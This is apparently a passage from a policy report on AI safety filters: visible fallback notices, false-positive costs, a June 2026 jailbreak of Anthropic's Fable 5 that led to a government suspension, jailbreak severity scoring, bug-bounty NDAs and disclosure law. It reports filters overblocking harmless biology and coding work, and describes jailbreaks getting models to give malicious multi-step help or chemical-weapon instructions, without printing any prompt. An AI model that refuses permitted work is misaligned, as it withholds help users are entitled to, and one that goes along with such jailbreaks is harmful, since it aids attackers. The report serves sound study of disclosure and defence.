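Telling users that a filter has acted doesn't settle whether Anthropic should restrict this work at all. *Behold Mythos!*, in the AI newsletter *The Batch*, raises concerns about limiting potential competitors even when users know about the limits. In a second post, Willison (2026) welcomed the visible fallback but thought it would be much better to drop this category of refusals entirely.

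### What visible filters cost

ClaudeDevs warned that making the safeguard visible would mean more false positives. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a figure for this safeguard, but it has measured how much Fable's visible filters hurt performance on ordinary tasks by comparing Fable with Mythos, which has fewer filters.

| Test | Mythos | Fable | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
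| Computer use, OSWorld-Verified (version 5) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 0 |
| Programming, SWE-bench Pro (version 5) | 80.3% | 80.0% | 0.3 |
| Programming, SWE-bench Verified (version 5) | 95.5% | 95.0% | 0.5 |
| Command-line work, Terminal-Bench 2.1 (version 5) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 3.7 |
| Long technical tasks, Terminal-Bench 4.0 (version 5.1) | 60.9% | 55.8% | 5.1 |

The filters barely affected scores on three of the tests but lowered them noticeably on the other two. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, 20.9% of attempts fell back to Opus 4.8, compared with fewer than 5% of all Fable 5 sessions at launch. If Fable 5 matched Mythos 5 on the remaining attempts, each fallback lowered the chance of success by about 18 percentage points on average. Opus 4.8 alone scored 82.7%, so the filters removed about 70% of the newer model's advantage.

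The Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks include physics simulations, formal proofs and programs for graphics chips. The software blogger paddo points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026) that none of this is cybersecurity work, although Anthropic attributes the 5.1-point gap to its cybersecurity filters. The blogger also gives a standard error of about two points for each score. If the two scores were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time, so 5.1 points is only a rough estimate. Anthropic says the filters in this test were earlier, less precise versions, so the current filters may reduce scores less.

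These averages hide large differences between users. A novelist may never see a fallback, while a biologist saw them constantly in the summer of 2026. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked because it feared that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and a more precise filter would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. *'Access versus catastrophe': Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the overblocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

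The August update, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, helped students and patients most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5.

In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that Claude Code users would see about 60% fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity filters. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that let people use Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities.

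The biology update is good evidence that a visible filter can be narrowed after launch, but weaker evidence that visibility caused the improvement. Anthropic credits its new rules and advice from experts, and even without complaints it would have known that the filter was blocking nearly all biology. Anthropic also hasn't said how much dangerous material the new classifier catches, so some of the reduction in blocking may have come from letting more of that material through.

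### Telling only those who ask

OpenAI tried something between a hidden filter and a visible one. It announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with a person in acute distress, to a reasoning model, which takes longer to think before it answers. It would do this whichever model the user had chosen.

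Later that month, users noticed that ChatGPT was switching models. On 28 September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that OpenAI was testing a system that could switch models for a single message when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked (reproduced in Willison, 2025). The Decoder pointed out that this was broader than the acute distress described in the original announcement. Paying customers complained that they couldn't turn the switching off, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*.

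Telling only the users who ask would be a poor compromise for a filter meant to stop misuse. Someone probing the filter would ask after every message and learn as much as they would from automatic notices, while most honest users wouldn't know to ask.

OpenAI's case is different because the company intended the second model to give better help, and few people in distress are probing a filter. Someone who has just described a terrible day might feel accused if a safety notice appeared. That risk is a reason to word the notice kindly or explain the system in advance, but not to leave users to discover the switching themselves.

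### What people do after a block

Evidence can partly settle whether a notice encourages people to follow the rules or to get round them. Nobody seems to have tested this on AI filters by showing notices to only some users, but researchers have studied it on social media.

Moderators on Reddit remove about a fifth of all posts, and don't always explain why. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) studied a sample of 32 million posts and found that users who received an explanation for a removal were less likely to have later posts removed than those who didn't. Explanations from automated accounts were about as effective as those from human moderators, which is encouraging for AI companies that can't have a person write every notice.

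In a companion study, *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (2019), Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 users a few hours after a removal. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, and 37% didn't understand why it had happened. People who had read the rules or received an explanation were more likely to think the removal fair and to post again. Explanations may also influence people who only see them. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) found that explanations of other users' removals significantly changed observers' behaviour.

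The Reddit studies weren't randomised. Moderators may explain more to users who seem willing to learn, or the communities that give explanations may be better run in other ways.

The results are also hard to apply to AI filters because users whose requests stop being blocked may have learned the rules or learned to disguise what they want. On Reddit, a user whose posts stay up has usually learned the rules, since moderators and readers can see what she posts. A company testing notices on an AI filter would have to check what users were getting from the model as well as how often the filter acted.

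China's block of Instagram shows how honest users can become evaders. On 29 September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked the service, which millions of people used for ordinary photographs. According to Lantern, which makes software for getting round censorship, a 2018 study by William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts found that one VPN app rose from 1,229th to 6th among iPhone downloads in China in a day. ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram* reports that users of one forum were posting several new VPN tutorials a minute.

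Many people gave up Instagram, but those who installed a VPN could also reach everything else the government had blocked, including Twitter and Facebook. Hobbs and Roberts called this a gateway effect. People only wanted to keep using a service they were used to, so the effect didn't require anger at the government or interest in politics.

An AI filter that blocks a lot of harmless work could have a similar effect. A programmer who learns a jailbreak to finish an ordinary task may share it, and it might also work on dangerous requests. This seems plausible, since about two-thirds of the people in Grosse and Ebert's survey who had met a refusal had tried to get past it.

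The Instagram case therefore supports part of Anthropic's original argument. If a hidden filter really is narrower, it gives fewer honest people a reason to learn how to evade filters. Research on censorship also suggests that small obstacles work best when people don't notice them.

But the Chinese users were reacting to the loss of a service they relied on, which they would have noticed even without a message. The Open Technology Fund, which supports anti-censorship software, says that the Great Firewall is effective most of the time and that people evade it when they are motivated enough. Fable 5's users had less motivation, because the model was too new for many people to depend on it and they still got an answer from Opus 4.8. To avoid a gateway effect, a company should worry more about how much harmless work it blocks, how suddenly it does so and what it offers instead than about whether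 it displays a message.

### How much should a notice reveal?

A notice can tell users that a filter acted, which policy applied, or what in the request triggered it. More detail helps both honest users and people probing the filter, but the benefit to each grows at a different rate.

| What the notice reveals | What an honest user can do with it | What a prober learns |
|---|---|---|
| A filter acted, and Opus 4.8 wrote this answer | Check the answer, exclude it from research or report a mistake | That this request failed |
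| The cybersecurity policy applied | Compare the request with the published policy, appeal, or apply for verified access | Which classifier caught it |
| A particular phrase or score triggered the filter | Correct a misunderstanding or remove an irrelevant attachment | What to change next |

The most valuable thing for an honest user to know is whether a filter acted. Knowing this removes the doubt that Ready described and lets researchers keep their results clean. It also helps probers, but they could often tell anyway, because most blocked requests end in an obvious refusal or a noticeably weaker answer.

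Telling users which policy a filter applied helps honest users much more than it helps people probing the filter. Someone writing code for a graphics chip who sees the word "cyber" can tell that the filter made a mistake, but someone who asked for ransomware already knows which policy he broke. The policy name is most informative when a request touches on several subjects, because it shows which one triggered the filter.

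Telling users exactly what triggered a filter is much riskier than telling them only the topic, as Anthropic's government testers showed when they had access to live scores. But the exact trigger is sometimes what an honest user most needs to know. If one paragraph in a 200-page report she attached set off the filter, being told only that the topic was "biology" won't help her much.

A company could tell a user that the problem was in her attachment and not in her question, without identifying the paragraph that triggered the filter. In experiments by Man and colleagues, carefully designed explanations barely helped attackers, while cruder ones helped them more, which suggests that such compromises can work. A company would still need to test its own notices before relying on them.

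Delaying the details could also help. If users received a detailed report of their fallbacks the next day, a prober would have to wait a day to learn from each attempt, while a researcher could still correct her results before publishing them. The basic notice should still be immediate, because someone about to run generated code or act on medical advice needs to know which model wrote it.

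## Who should be told when a filter fails?

When a filter fails, often only the person who got past it knows, and that person can tell the company, its rivals, a government, the public or nobody. Software security researchers argued for decades over the same choice and mostly agreed to tell the company first and everyone else later. AI companies have accepted private reports more readily than later public disclosure.

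### How software security does it

In what security researchers call coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw in a program reports it privately to the company that makes it. They agree on an embargo, often of a few months, during which the finder keeps the flaw secret and the company writes a fix. Then they publish the flaw, so that users know why they should install the fix. In full disclosure, the finder tells everyone immediately.

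The threat of publication gives the company a reason to fix the flaw quickly. Ashish Arora and colleagues, in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), found that a company was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment once the flaw was public. If that ratio stayed constant, a fix that would otherwise take 100 days on average would take about 40.

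But attackers read the announcement too. Suppose a flaw leads to one attack a day while few people know about it and five a day once it is public.

| What the finder does | Repair ready on | Attacks before the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes at once | Day 40 | 200 |
| Tells only the company and sets no deadline | Day 100 | 100 |
| Tells the company and publishes on day 60, and the company is on time | Day 60 | 60 |
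| Tells the company and publishes on day 60, but the company is 20 days late | Day 80 | 160 |

With these hypothetical numbers, a deadline works best if the company meets it. If the company misses it, the finder has to either publish and expose users, or wait and show every other company that the deadline was a bluff. Publishing immediately is better than a private report with no deadline only if it raises the number of daily attacks by less than two and a half times.

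The best evidence on how attackers respond to disclosure comes from Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*. They compared fully disclosed flaws with flaws disclosed to a limited group first, using 2.4 billion alerts from attack-monitoring systems at 960 firms. After full disclosure, attacks started sooner and reached more of the potential targets, but they also ended sooner, so the total number of attacks was about the same. Ransbotham and Mitra (2013), in *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, found slightly fewer attacks overall after immediate disclosure.

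In a summary for LSE Business Review, the two researchers suggest that the attacks ended early because firms defended themselves faster once they knew about a flaw, so attackers moved on to other flaws. They didn't conclude that limited disclosure was better. Their result is a form of displacement in time, and whether it helps depends on who gets attacked early. A firm with a large security team may be able to protect itself within hours of an announcement, while a small charity may not read it for a month.

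Mitra and Ransbotham also found that full disclosure had a larger effect in periods when people were reporting many other flaws, perhaps because attackers take advantage of overworked defenders. But finders weren't randomly assigned to a disclosure method. Some probably publish immediately because a company has ignored them, and a company that ignores reports may also be slow to protect its customers.

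### A repair that leaves the flaw in place

A programmer can often remove a software flaw by correcting a few lines of code, but an AI company usually can't fix a jailbreak that way, because the model still has the ability that the jailbreak unlocked. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*, Fable 5 could still find the software vulnerabilities that had caused the alarm after the June 2026 repair. The new classifier recognised requests to find them and sent those requests to a weaker model.

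That kind of repair can miss a reworded version of the same attack, as OpenAI's 2023 repair did. It also usually adds false positives, whereas a good software patch fixes the flaw without affecting the rest of the program.

A jailbreak can also work on more than one company's models. If it works on models from four companies and the finder tells only one, publishing it once that company has repaired its filter puts the other three at risk. The embargo therefore has to cover every affected company, but without a deadline, the slowest company could delay publication for everyone.

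Fixes for jailbreaks can reach users faster than fixes for ordinary software flaws. Software companies have to wait for users to install a patch, and some users never do. A company that runs a model on its own servers can repair the filter for every customer at once, so it has less reason to fear publication of the jailbreak after the repair. Developers of open-weight models can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

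### Eighteen days in June

In June 2026, a private report about a filter led a government to force an AI model off the market for the first time. The model was Anthropic's Fable 5, released on 9 June. Anthropic had said repeatedly that models of this class were too good at hacking for general release, but that Fable's filters made it safe enough to release.

That same day, Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute announced that its testers had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak. According to *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026), the testers had got malicious answers to single questions within hours, and after two more days could sometimes get the model to carry out several malicious steps. Davies disclosed a weakness publicly but didn't explain how to exploit it. The later accounts all point to Amazon as the cause of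 what followed, though some observers first thought it was his post.

Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, had promptly told Anthropic about the bypass that Amazon's researchers found. Nolan (2026) reports in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding to White House officials on Thursday, during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, but stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model. Politico's Cai and Haslett (2026) report a different version in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, citing a person familiar with the discussions who said Amazon was answering a government request for feedback.

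On Friday the government told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Nolan, the Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes. At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

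David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the government's side the next day, as *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026) reports. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had come forward with the jailbreak, and that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the model or withdraw it. "Dario refused," he wrote. He found it hard to understand how a company that had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon could call a jailbreak of it minor. He said that the government had acted "reluctantly" and wanted the model back on sale as soon as possible, and he denied any link to its earlier disputes with Anthropic. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns had damaged the government's trust, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness'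 triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the Friday evening, Anthropic wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence and that the order didn't explain the security concern in detail. The company had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. It said the vulnerabilities in the report were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no company could release a new model. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

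Two weeks of testing supported Anthropic on the technical question. Anthropic reports that several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. It also reports that all eight other models it names, including the small, cheap Haiku 4.5, could write the one exploit that Fable had produced. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal to gain from the result. But it worked with the government and Amazon on the review, and CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* describes the abilities in the report as "by all accounts" not cutting-edge.

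The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June. *Fable's return and fallout* reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited "significant progress" in the negotiations. The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the new classifier.

The government's case rests only partly on how serious the Amazon report was. According to CyberScoop, officials became convinced after the report that worse jailbreaks would soon follow. They also had to decide quickly, relying on a credible partner's account, about a model whose maker had spent months warning of its dangers. Waiting would have been a mistake if the problem had been as serious as the report made it sound.

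Still, one narrow jailbreak is weak evidence that a dangerous one is close, because every filter in use has narrow jailbreaks. Officials could also have asked the government's own testers to try the same task on other models, which would have taken much less than 18 days and perhaps no longer than the calls with Amodei.

The repair probably did honest users more harm than good. Programmers had to put up with more false positives, and blocking the jailbreak prevented very little harm if other models could do everything it made possible. Anthropic mainly gained permission to sell its model again. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the suspension but said the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

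The case may also affect whether people report jailbreaks. Amazon's researchers told the company first, as a software security researcher would advise. Within days, their finding led to the shutdown of a product that Amazon's own customers used. A tester at another company might now hesitate to write such a report, or might exaggerate it to get a response.

### How bad is a jailbreak?

Sacks and Amodei had no agreed way to describe what Amazon had found. In July, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

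Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores:

| Axis | What it measures | What gets a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other available tools can do the same |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | How little work it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries |
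| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential |

Capability gain measures how much a jailbreak helps with hacking, while ease of weaponization measures how little skill with language models someone needs to use it. A jailbreak that any teenager could use might produce only what a beginner's textbook contains, and one that gives expert hackers real help might require expertise in language models to operate.

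The total score sets a minimum level. Assessors can't go below it, but they can raise the level if the scores understate the risk, for instance when a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or when the company can't repair the filter soon. But a score of zero for capability gain ends the assessment, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 however broad, easy or public it is.

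Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in logging software used across the internet, which became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover it that month, when no other tool could, would have been serious. If a jailbreak got a model to do the same thing today, the jailbreak would score zero, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

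On Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would also score zero for capability gain and therefore be CJS-0. Sacks, who described it as making a cyberweapon operable, would presumably have scored it high. The dispute was almost entirely about capability gain, which independent testers can measure by giving other models the same task.

The rule is sensible because a filter can't protect people from something an attacker can easily get elsewhere, but it has a loophole. If the same jailbreak works on four companies' models, each company could point to the other three and claim that the jailbreak of its own model adds nothing, even though the four failures together might give attackers an ability they would otherwise lack. Anthropic avoided this in June by comparing Fable 5 with models that did the work without a jailbreak, and assessors would need to require that comparison every time.

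Discoverability poses a different problem. A jailbreak scores zero for discoverability while a trusted reporter keeps it secret, but the jailbreak can move up a level once she publishes it.

Scoring a jailbreak as zero while only its finder knows about it gives her a good reason to report it privately. It also lets the company quote a lower number for as long as she stays silent. At best, the company can confirm that she has told nobody, but it can't confirm that nobody else has found the same jailbreak. If a second person finds it independently, the zero was wrong from the start. A cautious assessor would score a secret jailbreak by how long it took to find, whether or not the finder can keep it secret.

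### Should finders have to keep quiet?

A bug bounty is a reward that a company pays to outsiders who report flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer bounties for jailbreaks that could help someone make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement to take part.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that these agreements are far too broad. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several of the companies they criticise. The table summarises their description of the options in August 2026.

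| Where a finder can report | Who can take part | May the finder publish later? | May the finder tell other companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's weapons bounty | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | Only with Anthropic's express consent, even after a repair | Unclear |
| OpenAI's weapons bounty | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | Only with OpenAI's consent | Unclear |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity programme for Fable 5 | Anyone, without an NDA or payment | Yes, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic | Yes |
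| Google's feedback button and legal form | Any user | No agreement applies | No agreement applies |
| SpaceXAI's safety email address | Anyone | No agreement applies | No agreement applies |

The last two options leave finders free to talk but give them little reason to expect a fix. Google doesn't acknowledge reports sent through its button, and the form has no place to describe a method. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

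The companies have a good reason for some secrecy. If a researcher posts a working jailbreak before the company fixes the flaw, somebody may use it, and if it helps them make a chemical weapon, the harm could be irreversible. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would let companies keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but they would allow researchers to describe their work in general terms after a repair or a reasonable wait. Researchers could also tell governments and any other company whose models were affected.

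Critics of nondisclosure terms object most strongly to those that never expire. The terms of Anthropic's weapons bounty cover jailbreaks "(even resolved ones)", and OpenAI's cover "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Under such terms, the public can't find out how many serious jailbreaks researchers have reported to a company or how long the company took to fix them.

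A company could reply that a jailbreak can still do harm after the company repairs its own filter, because the method may work on another model or return in a modified form. That is a strong argument for keeping the prompt secret and an equally strong one for telling the other companies about it, but the same agreements may forbid telling them.

Companies may have less respectable reasons too. Legal scholars have warned since 2024 that recording a risk may create evidence for a future negligence claim, so a company may prefer not to acknowledge reports at all. Companies also grade the reports themselves, mostly by unpublished criteria, and like to announce that their models withstood outside testing. Gleave writes that even with FAR.AI's contacts throughout the industry, companies dispute the severity of its findings and set their own timetable for repairs.

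Google thinks a disclosure programme is the wrong tool for jailbreaks because repairing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it prefers the reporting tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. Both could be right about different jailbreaks. Anthropic repaired Fable 5 in under three weeks, but one finding by its government testers led it to restructure its safeguards. If repairs do take a long time, Google needs detailed reports early, and a thumbs-down button can't provide them.

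Strict agreements may also push people towards selling or publishing jailbreaks, which the agreements are meant to prevent. Anthropic has argued that without a legitimate, well-paid way to report jailbreaks, a dishonest researcher might sell one on a black market. Honest researchers may post theirs on X, as many jailbreakers do. When OpenAI announced a bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, users of the forum Hacker News were mostly critical, and one wrote that the subject was exactly in their field but that an NDA was "a lot to ask". A few comments don't show how many skilled people the agreements deter, but the companies could find out by offering some applicants a looser one.

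Anthropic's cybersecurity programme is already close to what the critics want, apart from the lack of payment. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic made it more open than its weapons programme because of outside pressure after the Fable suspension, since the risks don't explain the difference. The timing supports their explanation. But when a jailbreak reveals a software vulnerability, a programmer can repair it far faster than anyone could protect people against a new pathogen. That could justify a longer embargo and stricter rules about details for biology, but it doesn't obviously justify a permanent ban on saying that a jailbreak existed.

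### A clearing house

Even a researcher with no NDA has to work out which companies a jailbreak affects and contact each of them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house to do this. It would accept reports year-round, check who was submitting them and grade them by a published standard. It would then notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo. Afterwards it would help the finder publish, pay a bounty with money from the companies, and release statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long they took to fix.

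One model for reporting filter failures is the CERT Coordination Center in the United States, which has accepted reports of software flaws and coordinated repairs between companies since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and three other universities took a first step towards an AI version by releasing FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI systems directly into the centre's existing process. The tool still depends on AI companies choosing to respond.

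Companies have started to share some information without a clearing house. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, arranged an agreement that lets members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind exchange information about jailbreaks, though outsiders can't see how much they use the agreement. Anthropic has also promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and let it test the repairs. It also promised to take part in a federal clearing house for software vulnerabilities, which an executive order created on 2 June.

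A clearing house would hold a collection of working jailbreaks for every major model, which spies and criminals would want to steal. If the companies paid for it, they might also influence its grades. The proposal to tell governments at the same time as companies looks riskier after June, because officials might act on a report before anyone had assessed it.

On the other hand, a clearing house might have prevented the June crisis. An independent grader could have tested the Amazon jailbreak on other models and told both sides whether it gave attackers anything new. Bessent would then have received a severity level from a grader with no stake in Anthropic, instead of a phone call from one of its investors. To work that quickly, the clearing house would need staff on call and access to the main models, and governments would have to agree to wait for its assessment.

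### What the law makes public

None of this is compulsory. Three laws and codes require companies to disclose some information about their safeguards, but they mostly cover plans, risk assessments and harm that has already happened.

| Rules | What a company must publish | What it may withhold | Who gets told more |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
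| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | Summaries of its safety framework and model reports, where these help to assess or reduce systemic risks | Details that would weaken its safeguards, and sensitive commercial information | The European Commission's AI Office |
| The EU's Digital Services Act | Its moderation rules and tools, with regular figures on automated moderation | For the largest services, parts of risk and audit reports that would create serious security weaknesses | Affected users and regulators |

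California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in 2025. Its most extensive requirements apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish summaries of how they assessed catastrophic risks and whether outsiders took part. If a developer redacts something, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

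SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, certain thefts of model weights and losses of control that cause death or injury, and some cases where a model deceives its developer. A jailbreak that a researcher finds and nobody exploits doesn't normally qualify. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but the state will publish anonymised summaries from 2027.

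The law does prohibit a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models. A developer could therefore keep quiet about a universal jailbreak for biological weapons, but it would be taking a legal risk if it told the public that it knew of none.

The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a company to show that it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories give the AI Office much more than they publish, including full safety frameworks and reports on their most capable models. They must update a model's report if they have reason to think its argument that the risk is acceptable no longer holds, and a severe jailbreak could give them that reason. They must also report serious incidents, with a first report due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and within ten days for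 a death. Like SB 53, these incident rules apply mainly after something has gone wrong.

The Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring disclosure about filters themselves. Services have to explain in their terms how they moderate content, including by algorithm, and most must publish indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate. When a service that hosts users' posts removes one, it generally has to give the user its reasons and disclose whether it used automation. It doesn't have to do this for deceptive, high-volume commercial content.

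The EU wrote the Act for services that carry or host what their users post. It clearly covers social networks, but it's less certain whether it covers a chatbot's own answers. An AI company that followed the same rules anyway would publish its false-positive rate and tell users why it had blocked them, but it wouldn't have to reveal that someone had found a way past the filter.

None of these rules would normally have required Anthropic to tell the public about the Amazon jailbreak. A company could go further than the rules require by publishing how many jailbreaks were reported to it, how severe they were and how long each took to fix. It could do this without publishing any prompts.

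## How can the net effect of a disclosure be calculated?

A company can estimate the effect of a disclosure by adding the harm that misusers do with its own model to the harm they do elsewhere after a filter stops them. Nobody has measured most of the inputs to this sum, so all the figures in the worked example are illustrative.

### Adding up the harm

Suppose 1,000 people a month each make one attempt to misuse a filtered model, and an attempt that gets past the filter does 1 unit of harm on average. Then

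**Harm = A × [s + (1 − s) × m × r]**

Here A is the number of attempts and s is the share that succeed. Of the people the filter blocks, a share m move to another tool, where each does r units of harm on average. If r is low, the other tool may be weak or have its own filter.

At the start, 10% of attempts succeed, 30% of the blocked people move, and r is 0.3. Out of 1,000 people, 100 succeed and do 100 units of harm. Of the 900 who are blocked, 270 move and do 81 units of harm (270 × 0.3). The total is 181 units.

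| Situation | Attempts | Harm on the filtered model | Harm elsewhere | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any disclosure | 1,000 | 100 | 81 | 181 |
| Policy disclosure deters 200 people from misusing any tool | 800 | 80 | 64.8 | 144.8 |
| Mechanism disclosure doubles the success rate to 20% | 1,000 | 200 | 72 | 272 |
| Outside testing then cuts the success rate to 5% | 1,000 | 50 | 85.5 | 135.5 |

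The policy disclosure reduces harm by a fifth, but only because the 200 people give up altogether. If they all switched to another tool instead, they would do 60 units of harm there and the total would be 204.8. That is more than if the company had said nothing, because most of them would have failed on the filtered model and then given up. The disclosure increases total harm if more than about 60% of the 200 switch.

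The amount of harm prevented also depends on who the 200 are. In Lazear's model, a threat mainly deters people with little to gain, and they may have been planning the milder kinds of misuse. If they would have done half as much harm as the average misuser, deterring them prevents about 18 units of harm instead of 36.

The mechanism disclosure adds 91 units of harm in the month before the repair. After that, the better filter prevents 45.5 units a month, which offsets the added harm in two months. If the repair takes three months, offsetting the harm takes six. Doubling the success rate is a guess at what a bad disclosure might do, though the figures are similar to those in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), where jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%.

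The two-month figure assumes that the disclosure caused the whole repair. If private testers could have cut the success rate to 7% without any publicity, harm would have fallen to 153.7 units a month anyway. The disclosure then prevents only 18.2 more units a month and takes five months to offset the harm it added. If private testers could have cut the rate to 5%, the disclosure never offsets that harm.

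Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, give a reason to think that disclosure helps. In their model, hackers choose which systems to examine, and closed systems take more effort to examine than open ones. If examining a closed filter takes 10 units of effort, and finding a flaw is worth 5 to a researcher and 50 to a criminal, only the criminal will examine it. They prove that when there are enough hackers, a criminal is more likely to be the first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one.

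This supports the fall to 5%, as long as the company fixes the flaws researchers report. But "open" in this model also covers paying researchers and promising not to sue them. A company could do both and get some of the benefit without publishing how its filter works.

### If everyone moved

A common criticism of filters is that they achieve nothing because a blocked person uses another tool. If everyone did this, and the other tool were just as harmful, m and r would both be 1, and total harm would be 1,000 units a month no matter how many attempts the filter blocked.

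| What blocked people do | Harm the filter prevents | Extra harm if a disclosure doubles the success rate to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% move, and r is 0.3 | 819 | 91 |
| All move, and r is 0.3 | 630 | 70 |
| All move, and r is 0.9 | 90 | 10 |
| All move, and r is 1 | 0 | 0 |

The disclosure lets through 100 of the 900 people whom the filter used to block, so the extra harm is always a ninth of the harm the filter prevents. A critic therefore can't claim both that displacement is complete and that revealing how the filter works is dangerous. Likewise, a company that plays down a leak of its filter's design because misusers have plenty of alternatives is admitting that the filter prevents little harm.

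The critic might reply that several companies' filters share a design, so revealing one weakens them all. If so, the other filters were preventing some harm before the disclosure, and displacement wasn't complete. A better reply is that displacement differs between kinds of misuse. It may be nearly complete for fake sexual images but far from complete for software exploits, in which case each needs a separate calculation.

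The value of r can even be above 1, for instance if the next tool has no reviewers who might report a crime. If everyone moves and r is 1.2, total harm is 1,180 before the mechanism disclosure and 1,160 after it. The disclosure reduces harm because the filter was increasing it.

Researchers who study open-weight models use similar reasoning under the name "marginal risk". *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing each new model with existing tools to see what risk it adds, but notes that most evaluations still don't do this systematically. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

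In FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak differed more than a hundredfold across four leading models, so a person blocked by a well-protected model may have an easier option. FAR.AI also thinks such a person is unlikely to give up, which would put m well above 30%. But it tested models and didn't track what blocked people do.

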